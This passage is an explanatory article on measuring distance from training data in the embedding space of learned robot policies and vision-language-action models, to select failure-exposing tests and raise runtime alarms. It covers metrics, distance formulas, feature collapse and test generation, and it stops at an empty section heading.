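# Distance from training data as a guide to testing learned robot policies and predicting their failures

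## Learned robot policies and the idea of measuring distance from their training data

A learned robot policy is a function, now almost always a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into its next movement. The observations are camera images, readings of the robot's own joints and gripper, and often a written instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf". Engineers fit the policy to recorded examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and they trust it most in situations that look like those examples.

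One way to anticipate a learned policy's failures is to measure how far a new situation lies from the training examples and treat a large distance as a warning. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied this idea to robot arms, both to choose tests likely to expose a fault and to raise an alarm while the arm is moving. How good the warning is depends a good deal on what the distance is used to predict.

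### How a policy learns and how it fails

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, and the recorded observations and actions form a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network to give high probability to what the person did in each recorded situation, a method called behaviour cloning. Many recent policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the network processes a new image.

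A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that engineers build on a model already trained on web images and text, so that it can follow written instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the name to the 2023 model RT-2 and puts most recent VLAs at 3 to 7 billion parameters. One of the best known, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of remotely controlled robot work, a large dataset that still covers only a small fraction of the world's kitchens.

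A rollout is one execution of a policy, from a starting situation until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. A failure rate always depends on how the task defines success. In the mug-grasping trials of *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), the robot must hold the mug stably by its handle and lift it at least 10 cm above the table. A trial can fail because the mug tips or falls, the gripper closes without grasping the handle, or time runs out before the gripper closes. A robot that lifted the mug neatly by the rim would also fail.

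Ordinary machine learning assumes that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same source as its training inputs. This assumption fails for a robot because its own actions affect what its cameras record next. Suppose the gripper arrives a centimetre to the left of where any demonstrator put it. The next image shows a misaligned grasp that no demonstration contains. The policy must then extrapolate to choose its next action, which can lead to an image even less like those in the demonstrations.

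*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how bad this can get. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the demonstrator visited, then over $T$ steps on its own it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average, rather than the $T\epsilon$ one might expect. The square arises because an error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. With 100 steps and one error per thousand, the expected count rises from 0.1 to as much as 10. In DAgger, the paper's remedy, the policy runs on its own, the expert supplies the correct actions for the situations it reaches, and the policy is retrained with those actions. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected count then grows only in proportion to $T$.

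Compounding error may not fully explain why learned policies fail. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for simulated arms on an endless stream of new demonstrations. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. Compounding error could explain this result, since fewer decisions mean fewer chances to err. But it fits less well with another study they cite, in which a policy trained on human data chose an action at every step from an older observation and matched a policy that committed to several actions at once. The results are also awkward for the idea of predicting failures from distance to the training data, because the demonstrations covered the starting scenes so densely that no distance measured at the start would have flagged the failures of the one-action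 policies.

Other failures come from changes in the scene, and distance from training data looks more promising as a way to predict these. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, several VLAs succeed more than 97% of the time. Kadam and Parsa report that two models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. They also report that success dropped from about 95% to under 30% in a separate suite of tests that moved the camera or changed the arm's starting pose. A useful distance measure would have to detect changes that a person would barely notice.

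### Missing data and real choice

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data a policy is trained on. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a cup that a person can pick up by the handle or by the rim. If half the demonstrators use each grasp, a policy that has learned the task perfectly will still be split between them, and more demonstrations would not change that. This need not do any harm if the policy commits to one grasp. A policy that averages them will aim between the handle and the rim and grasp neither, which is one reason many current policies sample an action from a learned distribution.

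If the mug is lying on its side, a position that no demonstrator dealt with, the policy will still output an action, but the data do not determine which action is right. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a handful of new demonstrations would resolve it. Senanayake (2024), in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI and Robot Learning*, writes that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and grows with distance from them. Distance is therefore a candidate for measuring it.

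The spread of the policy's own proposed actions is an unreliable substitute for distance from the training data. For the upright mug, the spread is wide although data are plentiful, and for the fallen mug, the policy may propose the same wrong action every time. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, accordingly classify scores built from the spread of a single policy's predictions as mainly aleatoric. An input distance depends only on where the new input lies relative to the training inputs.

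### The hypothesis and its two steps

The hypothesis is that a learned robot policy is more likely to fail on inputs far from its training data. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that a test far from its nearest training samples is more likely to expose a failure because the model had little supervision there.

A network represents each input as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. The input distance measures how far the embedding of a new input is from those of a stored reference set, usually drawn from the demonstrations, so it is not a physical distance such as centimetres on the table. Predicting failure from this distance relies on two assumptions. The first is that a large distance means the situation is unfamiliar, in the sense that the demonstrations offer little guidance on it. The second is that the policy tends to fail in unfamiliar situations.

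An image can be far from the training data even when the task is familiar. If somebody hangs a bright poster behind the kitchen counter, the poster fills a third of the image and may move the embedding a long way, although the mug stands where it always stood and the demonstrations cover everything the task depends on. A policy can also succeed in an unfamiliar situation. If no demonstration contains a mug with a square handle, the policy may still lift one by closing the gripper as it would on a round handle. Failures can also occur close to the training data. A wet mug in a thoroughly demonstrated spot can slip out of the gripper, even when nothing in the starting image looks unusual.

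Keller and colleagues found similar cases in simulation, using distance-like scores on a small VLA. Mild noise on the camera images raised the wrist camera's score with no observed drop in the success rate. When they added a 3 cm error to the reported gripper position, one of their two scores for the policy as a whole did not separate the altered inputs from clean ones at all. Among the changes that the other score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure.

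The hypothesis concerns likelihoods, so these exceptions do not refute it. They do mean that a score can be excellent at detecting novelty but mediocre at predicting failure. Some methods therefore treat the two separately. ThriftyDAgger, a training method described in *Physical AI*, makes separate estimates of novelty and risk, and has the robot request human help when either is high.

"More likely" to fail can mean that the robot will do worse at stacking bowls than at lifting mugs, that it will fail more often at some mug positions than at others, or that the current rollout is about to go wrong. A score that separates tasks with many demonstrations from tasks with none may correctly rank bowls against mugs but still be useless for telling which of two mug positions is riskier.

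### Choosing tests and raising alarms

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes offline testing, which developers do before deploying a system, from online testing, which continues once the system is in use and includes runtime monitoring. Distance from the training data has a role in both, but the requirements differ between them.

Before deployment, a tester can generate thousands of candidate scenes by computer but has time to run only a few hundred. Each scene has to be scored from its starting situation alone. The tester runs the highest-ranked scenes, so the scores only need to put the scenes in order, and a poorly chosen scene wastes a test.

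An alarm has to score observations repeatedly during the rollout, and it needs a threshold as well as a ranking. A false alarm stops a robot that was working correctly, and a missed failure may result in damage, such as a broken mug. The reference set also changes. For decisions before execution, Keller and colleagues stored only the first observation of each demonstration, roughly 1,400 to 1,500 in total. To score rollouts in progress, they stored every tenth frame, because a half-finished grasp looks very different from an opening scene.

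Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed choosing test inputs by how differently a network behaves on them than on its training data, and tried this on systems from simple image classifiers to driving platforms. By 2020 researchers had applied the idea to question answering and to an industrial driving project, in work cited by *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021). Early work rarely tested policies that act over many steps. Of the 144 papers that Zhang and colleagues collected, around 120 tested supervised learning and one tested reinforcement learning. Researchers extended the idea to robot policies in 2025 and 2026, where it applies less directly. A classifier answers an image in one step, whereas a robot takes hundreds of steps between its starting situation and its success or failure, and much can happen during them that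 the first image does not show.

### Four measures

Studies of distance report their results in a few standard measures.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a failure and a success. The 0.9 is higher than all three success scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every failure above every success gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not determine which score should trigger an alarm.

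Balanced accuracy applies once somebody has fixed that level. It is the average of the share of failures that the alarm catches and the share of successes for which it stays silent. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts fail. An alarm that never sounds is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. An alarm that catches 8 of the 10 failures and stays silent for 72 of the 90 successes scores 80% on both measures. When failures are rare, plain accuracy can therefore rank an alarm that catches none of them above one that catches most.

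Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares two orderings. It runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and a value near 0 means that the orders are barely related. If four tasks have average distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and failure rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 80%, the two orders match except that the middle two tasks are swapped, and Spearman's correlation is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the last task failed 35% of the time, because only the order counts. Correlating distance with success instead of failure reverses the sign, and some authors flip it back so that higher is better.

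A conformal threshold is an alarm level chosen to limit false alarms. To set it, the tester runs the policy, keeps successful rollouts that were not used to build the score, and gives each one a single number, such as its highest score. With $n$ such numbers and a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. For 99 rollouts and a limit of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest number.

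The reasoning holds whatever the shape of the distribution. When 99 scores are sorted, they leave 100 gaps where a new score can fall, counting the two ends. If the new rollout comes from the same source as the old ones, every gap is equally likely. Ten of the gaps lie above the 90th score, so a new success sets off the alarm at most 10% of the time, on average over the draws of held-out data. With only 9 scores, the same limit forces the threshold up to the largest of them, and with 8 no score is high enough.

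The bound on false alarms depends on the new data resembling the held-out data. If the robot is moved to a kitchen where every scene lies further from the demonstrations, successful rollouts may set off the alarm far more often than one time in ten. The bound also does not cover missed failures. If failing rollouts score no higher than successful ones, the false alarm rate will stay within the bound, but the alarm will catch only about a tenth of the failures.

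## Choosing a representation and computing the distance

Measuring how far a scene is from the training data requires choosing which layer of the network to read, how to condense its output into one vector, which training inputs to store for comparison, and which distance formula to apply. Each choice can change which scenes count as unfamiliar. Researchers first encountered most of the difficulties while working with image classifiers.

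### Surprise adequacy

Kim's 2018 method, surprise adequacy, represents an input by its activation trace, an embedding made up of the values that a chosen set of neurons takes when the network processes the input. The surprise of a new input is the difference between its trace and those of the training inputs.

The distance-based version, DSA, is a ratio. Suppose a classifier labels a new image $x$ as a cat. Among the training images that the classifier also labels as cats, let $x_a$ be the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x$. Among the training images with any other label, let $x_b$ be the one nearest to $x_a$. Then

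$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

where $a(\cdot)$ is the trace and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. If the new image lies 3 units from the nearest cat, and that cat lies 6 units from the nearest non-cat, the DSA is 0.5. The distance on the bottom runs from the known cat, not from the new image, and acts as a local yardstick: 3 units count for more where the classes lie close together.

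A likelihood-based version, LSA, needs no classes. It places a small smooth bump on every training trace and adds up the bumps at the new trace to estimate the density of training data there. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, so it is high where training data are sparse.

DSA cannot be applied directly to a robot policy, because a policy has no classes. For networks that predict a steering angle, Kim used only LSA, arguing that without class boundaries a large distance to another training input is not very informative, because the new input may still lie in a crowded region. This objection mostly does not apply to the distances that researchers now use for robots, since an input in a crowded region is close to its nearest neighbour.

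Kim found that classifiers made more mistakes on more surprising images. But Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) found in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* that simpler scores based on a classifier's own output probabilities tracked its mistakes better than either version of surprise adequacy. Many robot policies output continuous movements without such probabilities, which is one reason to use distance.

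The scores also depend on randomness in training. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* trained the same small digit classifier 100 times, varying only random influences such as the initial weights. It measured how well each score separated ordinary digits from altered ones, whether or not the classifier labeled them correctly. On digits altered to mislead the network, the AUROC of LSA ranged from 0.882 to 0.963. DSA varied less, with a mean of 0.971 and a range of 0.023. On realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast, the means fell to 0.835 for DSA and 0.779 for LSA. Robotics teams therefore have reason to recheck a score after every retraining, even if the code has not changed.

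### Which layer to read

The best layer varies, and it is not always the deepest, even though that layer lies closest to the decision. In Kim's results, LSA computed from the last hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.38 for one type of misleading digit, worse than guessing, while each of the three earlier layers gave more than 0.99. On a classifier of small photographs, DSA detected the same type of alteration best from the deepest layer (0.95, against 0.79 from the first). For another type, DSA worked best from a middle layer (0.83) and dropped to 0.70 at the deepest.

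In a VLA, the choice of layer also determines whether the representation describes each input separately, as in early layers, or the combination on which the action depends, as in late layers. The network first turns each camera image and the instruction into tokens, which are vectors that each represent a patch of the image or a piece of a word. A transformer then mixes the tokens, so the vector for a word can come to depend on the image, and a final component produces the action.

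Most researchers take the representation from a late layer. Liao and colleagues use the fused hidden state just before the component that outputs the action, reasoning that it holds the information the decision depends on. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) study diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action chunk. They use the mixed image and instruction vectors that the refining component receives, before any noise enters.

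Embeddings read from inside the refining component depend on the noise as well as on the scene, so two readings of the same scene differ. The closely related flow-matching policies have the same problem. To solve it, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) draws one noise sample, reuses it for every observation, and reads the network at the first refinement step. At that step the noise has the same distribution whatever the scene, so one sample is equally typical for all scenes, whereas a partly refined action at a later step may be typical in one scene and unusual in another.

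Other groups have made different choices. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) also reads the VLA π0.5 at the first step, but starts from a vector of zeros. That makes the embedding reproducible, but the input is odd because a typical noise sample for a chunk of 50 seven-number actions has a length of about 19. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes reading the same policy at the final step. Keller and colleagues use the ninth step of ten, with fixed noise, and acknowledge that they chose their settings through limited exploration, not a systematic search.

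### How to pool the tokens

A layer outputs one vector for each token, often hundreds in total, but most distances need a single vector, so researchers usually average the vectors. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every action dimension at every step of the chunk, and *Red-Teaming* averages over action dimensions and steps to get one vector of 4,096 numbers. For the earlier model OpenVLA, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* averages over layers as well.

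Averaging hides local changes. If a misplaced mug shifts one of 100 image tokens by 5 units and the others stay the same, the average shifts by only 0.05. Keller and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging the tokens of each camera and of the instruction separately. They then join the three averages, each with 960 numbers, to eight numbers for the robot's state, giving 2,888 in all. For runtime alarms, Seligmann and colleagues do not average across token positions.

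Many pipelines shorten the vector further with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the stored embeddings vary most. Keller and colleagues keep 512 components in one of their scores, and *Red-Teaming* keeps two. This step can make novelty harder to detect. If the table had the same height in every demonstration, table height accounts for almost none of the variation in the stored embeddings, and the analysis may drop the direction that would distinguish a lower table.

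### Which training inputs to store

Engineers must decide whether to store opening scenes or frames from whole demonstrations, and how many. A sample is often enough. Majumdar and colleagues store a random subset of the training data. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, keeping a random third of the training digits lowered the AUROC of DSA on misleading digits by less than 1% and cut the computing time to about a third.

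Random sampling is riskier for robot data sets than for a collection of 60,000 digits. If only one demonstration shows a mug at the far edge of the table, a random sample may leave it out, and a situation from the training data will then look new. Removing near-duplicates is safer. If two stored embeddings lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, deleting one can raise the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour by at most $\epsilon$. In the digit experiments, this method did about as well as random sampling, although searching for near-duplicates takes longer.

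Retraining changes the embeddings, so engineers must then pass every stored input through the new network. The reference set also contains only what the demonstrators showed, so a scene identical to a stored one gets a distance of zero even if the policy never learned to handle it.

### Four distance formulas

Let $z$ be the embedding of a new input and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ the stored embeddings, each a vector of $d$ numbers.

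**Cosine distance** compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$d_{\cos}(z,z_i)=1-\frac{z\cdot z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Liao and colleagues prefer it because they expect a fused embedding's direction to carry more of the meaning than its length, which can vary with the scale of the inputs.

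One can score the new input by the smallest of its $N$ distances, but a single unusual demonstration can then make a strange scene look familiar. Majumdar and colleagues therefore average the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours. If the three smallest distances are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.45, the nearest-neighbour score is 0.05, but the average of the three is 0.30.

**Euclidean distance** is the ordinary straight-line distance:

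$$d_{E}(z,z_i)=\lVert z-z_i\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j}(z_j-z_{ij})^2}$$

where $j$ runs over the $d$ coordinates. The two formulas can disagree completely. The vectors (1,0) and (10,0) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, while their Euclidean distance is 9. Which answer is right depends on whether length carries information in the layer in question.

Cosine distance also depends on where the origin lies. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) have a cosine distance of 1. If the network adds 100 to every coordinate, they become (101,100) and (100,101), and their cosine distance falls to about 0.00005, although their Euclidean distance has not changed. Subtracting the average embedding first avoids this. A weakness of Euclidean distance is that a coordinate that varies by hundreds far outweighs one that varies by tenths.

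**Mahalanobis distance** corrects for such differences of scale. It measures how far the new embedding lies from the mean $\mu$ of the stored ones, relative to how much they vary in that direction:

$$d_{M}(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 2 and 0.5). A deviation of 2 is one standard deviation along the first coordinate, which gives a distance of 1, but four standard deviations along the second, which gives a distance of 4.

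With fewer stored embeddings than coordinates, some directions show no variation, and the formula would divide by zero. Seligmann and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant to every variance. The formula also treats the training data as a single cloud, which is harder to fix. Suppose half the demonstrations have an embedding near −5 on some axis and half near +5, because they come from two tasks. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 5. A new input at 0, where there are no data, gets a distance of 0, while the demonstrations get a distance of 1. For a policy trained on many tasks, it makes sense to compute a separate mean for each task or to use the nearest neighbours instead.

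**Kernel variance** comes from Gaussian processes, a method for estimating an unknown smooth function from its values at a few points, with an error bar on each estimate. The error bar depends on where the known points lie and not on the values found there. Keller and colleagues use the error bar alone, as a measure of how well the stored embeddings cover the new one. They first define the similarity of two embeddings as

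$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the bandwidth $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The score is then

$$u(z)=1-k_z^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_z$$

where $k_z$ lists the similarities between the new embedding and the $N$ stored ones, $K$ holds the similarities among the stored ones, and $\lambda$ is a small number called the ridge, which keeps the calculation stable. The score is close to 0 at a stored embedding and close to 1 far from all of them.

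With one stored embedding and a negligible ridge, the score at distance $r$ reduces to $1-\exp(-r^2/\ell^2)$, which is about 0.22 at half a bandwidth, 0.63 at one bandwidth and 0.98 at two. Kernel variance differs from a nearest-neighbour distance in how it combines neighbours. If the new embedding is one bandwidth from the stored one, adding a second stored embedding at the same distance on the opposite side lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.35, because the new input now lies between two known points. Adding a duplicate of the first embedding instead leaves the score at 0.63, because it adds no coverage. The distance to the nearest neighbour is one bandwidth in all three cases.

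The drawback is that someone has to choose a bandwidth. If it is too small, nearly every new input scores close to 1, and if it is too large, nearly every one scores close to 0. For one of their scores, Keller and colleagues set the bandwidth so that the similarity is 0.5 at the typical distance between a stored embedding and its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k$ about the square root of $N$. With 1,437 stored observations, $k$ is 38.

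The formulas can be combined. Keller and colleagues first whiten the embeddings, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, which makes straight-line distance behave like Mahalanobis distance. They then apply the kernel.

The approximate costs are as follows:

| Distance | One-time work after embedding the reference set | Numbers to store | Work per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
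| Cosine or Euclidean, nearest neighbours | none | $Nd$ | $Nd$ |
| Mahalanobis, to the mean | $Nd^2+d^3$ | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| Kernel variance | $N^2d+N^3$ | $N^2+Nd$ | $N^2+Nd$ |

With 10,000 stored embeddings of 1,000 numbers each, a nearest-neighbour search takes about 10 million multiplications. A policy with 3 billion parameters performs roughly 3 billion per token, so the search adds little computation. Kernel variance is harder to scale because the work in its main setup step grows with the cube of the reference set's size, so doubling the set multiplies that work by eight. Keller and colleagues fitted about 1,500 observations in well under a second and about 10,000 without difficulty on a graphics processor. For larger sets, a standard approximation replaces the $N$ stored points with $m$ representative ones and cuts the work from $N^3$ to about $m^2N$.

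Some scores also compare the policy's proposed action with the actions in nearby demonstrations, which makes them useful for ranking tests.

### What each representation detects

Keller and colleagues show how much it matters where in the policy the score is computed. They attached kernel-variance scores, which they call heads, to several places in SmolVLA, a small VLA they had trained on ten LIBERO tasks. Four heads each read one input before the transformer mixes them: the workspace camera, the wrist camera, the instruction or the robot's reported state. Four more read the tokens from the same inputs after mixing. Two others cover the whole policy. The context head reads the output of the vision-language part, and the decoder head reads the part that produces the actions.

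The researchers then altered the opening observations in 17 ways and computed the AUROC for telling altered observations from clean ones within the same task. For comparison, they measured how much two separately trained policies disagreed. The table below shows some of the results, averaged over three training runs. The second column gives the best result from any head that reads a single input before mixing.

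| Change to the opening observation | Best single-input head | Context head | Decoder head | Two-policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in the instruction | 1.00 (instruction) | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Workspace camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 (workspace camera) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.92 (wrist camera) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Target 75% hidden from the workspace camera | 0.69 (workspace camera) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
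| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 1.00 (robot state) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction naming objects absent from the scene | 0.50 (all four) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The context head, a whole-policy score, misses the wrong gripper position entirely, although the head on the raw state detects it perfectly. This is probably because the wrong position changes only a few of the robot's eight state numbers, and the context head joins those eight to 2,880 others and then discards most of the directions. The transformer also seems to weaken the signal earlier, since a head that reads the state token after mixing reaches only 0.69.

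The result is the opposite when the instruction names absent objects, for example when a robot is asked to put a mug in the microwave and neither is in front of it. The instruction and the scene each appear in the training data, but never together, so no head that reads a single input can detect the mismatch, whatever formula it uses. After the transformer has mixed the inputs, the head on the instruction tokens reaches 0.81 and the head on the state token reaches 0.99, even though the state itself is normal.

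Some of the perfect scores are easy to achieve because each LIBERO task has a fixed instruction. An unaltered instruction matches a stored one exactly, so any rewording gets a higher distance score. The instruction head gives an AUROC of 1.00 for both a typo and a translation into German. In a home where people phrase requests as they like, it would flag nearly every request.

The decoder head also detects a typo, which leaves the task unchanged, more reliably than a 10 cm shift in the target object's position (0.97 against 0.82). So how easily a score detects a change is a poor guide to how much the change alters the task, and neither of these establishes whether the change makes the policy fail.

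Over all 17 changes, the decoder head averaged 0.86, the context head 0.81 and two-policy disagreement 0.80. When the researchers introduced changes during a rollout instead, the three scores were closer, at 0.79, 0.80 and 0.76. In that setting, a change to one input affects the others by changing how the robot moves. For example, after a switch to another task's instruction, the head on the raw instruction stayed at 0.50 because that instruction was also familiar, but the head on the raw robot state rose to 0.68 as the arm moved in a different direction.

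### Feature collapse

All these scores work only if unfamiliar inputs receive unfamiliar embeddings. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) stresses that distance in a network's embedding space can stand in for epistemic uncertainty only if the space has suitable properties. The scores fail when the network maps new kinds of input onto nearly the same embeddings as familiar ones, which researchers call feature collapse. Changing the formula cannot fix this, because two inputs with the same embedding get the same score from any formula applied to it.

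van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line, since that was enough to tell the clusters apart, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of them.

The same can happen with real images. The researchers trained classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether the uncertainty scores separated those photographs from pictures of house numbers. With an unconstrained network, one method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, although the classifier was 93.6% accurate. With a network built to preserve distances, the AUROC was 0.959 and the accuracy 95.7%. For a second method, the AUROC was 0.876 with the unconstrained network and 0.958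 with the distance-preserving one. The networks also differed in architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

The constraint in question is a pair of bounds on the network's embedding function $h$, which *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) sets out:

$$L_1\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\,d(x,x')$$

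Here $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two inputs, ideally one that reflects real differences and not just pixel differences, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same embedding. For example, if $L_1$ is 0.5, two inputs 10 units apart must have embeddings at least 5 units apart. The upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the embedding.

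Engineers can encourage both properties by penalising steep or flat responses during training, by using an invertible network, or by limiting how far each layer can stretch its input while also passing the original input forward. van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the last method because it was stable and needed little computation. All three methods change how the network is built or trained. Keller and colleagues wanted scores that would work with any existing policy, so they left SmolVLA unchanged and accepted the risk of collapse.

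Training a VLA only to reproduce actions can collapse its representation by discarding visual differences that do not change the action (*FiberTune*, 2026). *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) found that simple fine-tuning on robot actions degrades the visual representations a VLA inherits from its original vision-language model.

Discarding detail is often desirable, since a policy that ignores the colour of the wallpaper will cope better with a new kitchen. It causes problems when a detail that never mattered in the demonstrations matters later. If every mug in the training data was empty, nothing in training teaches the network to represent whether a mug is full. A full mug may then get the same embedding as an empty one, and a distance near zero, even though the robot is about to spill it.

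A network's embeddings can collapse even when it performs well on the usual tests. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks both classified about 99% of points correctly, although the embeddings of one had collapsed. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes checking for collapse directly by removing the examples with some chosen feature from the training data, retraining the network, and evaluating it on both the remaining and the removed examples. For instance, an engineer could remove every example with a red mug and see whether the retrained network embeds red mugs separately from the remaining examples.

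Retraining a large VLA for every such check takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to change one thing in the input and compare several layers, as Keller and colleagues did. If a head on the raw input detects the change but a head on a later layer misses it, the information was weakened or lost in between, through collapse, averaging or the removal of directions. A pass shows only that the network preserves the differences that were tested.

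### The cost compared with a second policy

The main alternative to measuring distance is to train a second policy on the same demonstrations and see where the two disagree. They should have learned the same behaviour where data are plentiful, but may extrapolate differently where data are missing. Measuring their disagreement does not require a reference set.

Keller and colleagues timed both approaches on SmolVLA. Scoring 500 starting situations on one graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the context head, 8.9 minutes with the decoder head and 38.8 minutes with two-policy disagreement. Per situation, the context head took about a tenth of a second and disagreement nearly 5 seconds. The context head spends most of its time running the vision-language part of the policy, which the robot has to run anyway to act. The decoder head is slower because it repeats nine of the ten steps that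 produce an action.

The difference in preparation time is even larger. In an experiment where the policy learned from new demonstrations over 15 rounds, preparing and computing the context head's scores took about 1 minute per round. Disagreement took 43.8 minutes per round, including 34.8 minutes to update the second policy. Over the whole experiment, the context head took about 15 minutes and disagreement took about 15 hours, including the second policy's initial training. SmolVLA is small, and the absolute time saving should grow for larger policies, because a larger second policy takes longer to train, while factorising the kernel matrix takes the same time regardless of policy size.

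These timings favour single-policy scores over a second policy, but they do not show which single-policy score to use. Keller and colleagues did not compare kernel variance with an equally fast alternative, such as the average cosine distance to a few neighbours, on the same policy. It is still unclear whether kernel variance detects anything that a plain nearest-neighbour search would miss.

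## Generating candidate tests and ranking them

A distance score can rank test scenes, but a separate generator has to create them. The ranking is limited to what the generator produces, so if it never produces a scene with a mug on its side, the ranking won't include one. Some generators place objects at random, and others search for difficult scenes. Majumdar and colleagues edit real camera images instead.

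### Random scenes

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first automatic test generators for VLAs. The generator runs in a simulator and varies ten properties of a scene: the type, position and orientation of the objects involved in the task; the type, position, orientation and number of distracting objects; the brightness of the light; and the position and orientation of the camera.

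For each scene, the program draws the task's objects from a database, checks that they make sense for the task, and gives them random poses. It can then add distractors, change the light and move the camera. In the experiments, the light was up to 20 times brighter or dimmer than the default, and the camera moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5° around each axis.

Wang and colleagues generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024. On average, the models succeeded in about 13% of the scenes where the task was to pick up an object and 0.5% of those where it was to put one object into another. The success rate for picking up fell to about 3% with unfamiliar objects. When the researchers repeated the 1,434 rollouts that had succeeded under default conditions, 61% succeeded again with altered lighting and 34% with a moved camera. Chance may account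 for part of the loss, because each scene had run only once per model and some of the successful rollouts might have failed if repeated without any change.

To check that the scenes were varied enough, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the desk the target objects covered. Ten scenes covered about 10% of the possible positions, 100 scenes covered 62% to 66%, and 1,000 covered all of them. Random placement on a desk divided into 100 cells would give figures close to these, with 100 placements reaching $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of the cells. So in a suite of 100 random scenes, more than a third put the object roughly where an earlier scene had.

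Random generation is easy to combine with a distance score. One simulated rollout took about 20 seconds, so running 10,000 scenes would take about 55 hours, whereas scoring a scene takes only one pass through the policy. Wang and colleagues suggested test selection as a next step, and Liao and colleagues did this, using scenes from VLATest as their candidate pool.

Ranking tests adds little if the policy fails almost everywhere. At a success rate of 0.5%, for example, nearly any choice of scenes will produce failures. Ranking also cannot make up for a poor pool of candidate scenes. Liao and colleagues inspected the 92 selected tests that their policies had passed and attributed 58 of them to the generator, which had produced too many ineffective scenes for their selection method to avoid.

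### Searching for difficult scenes

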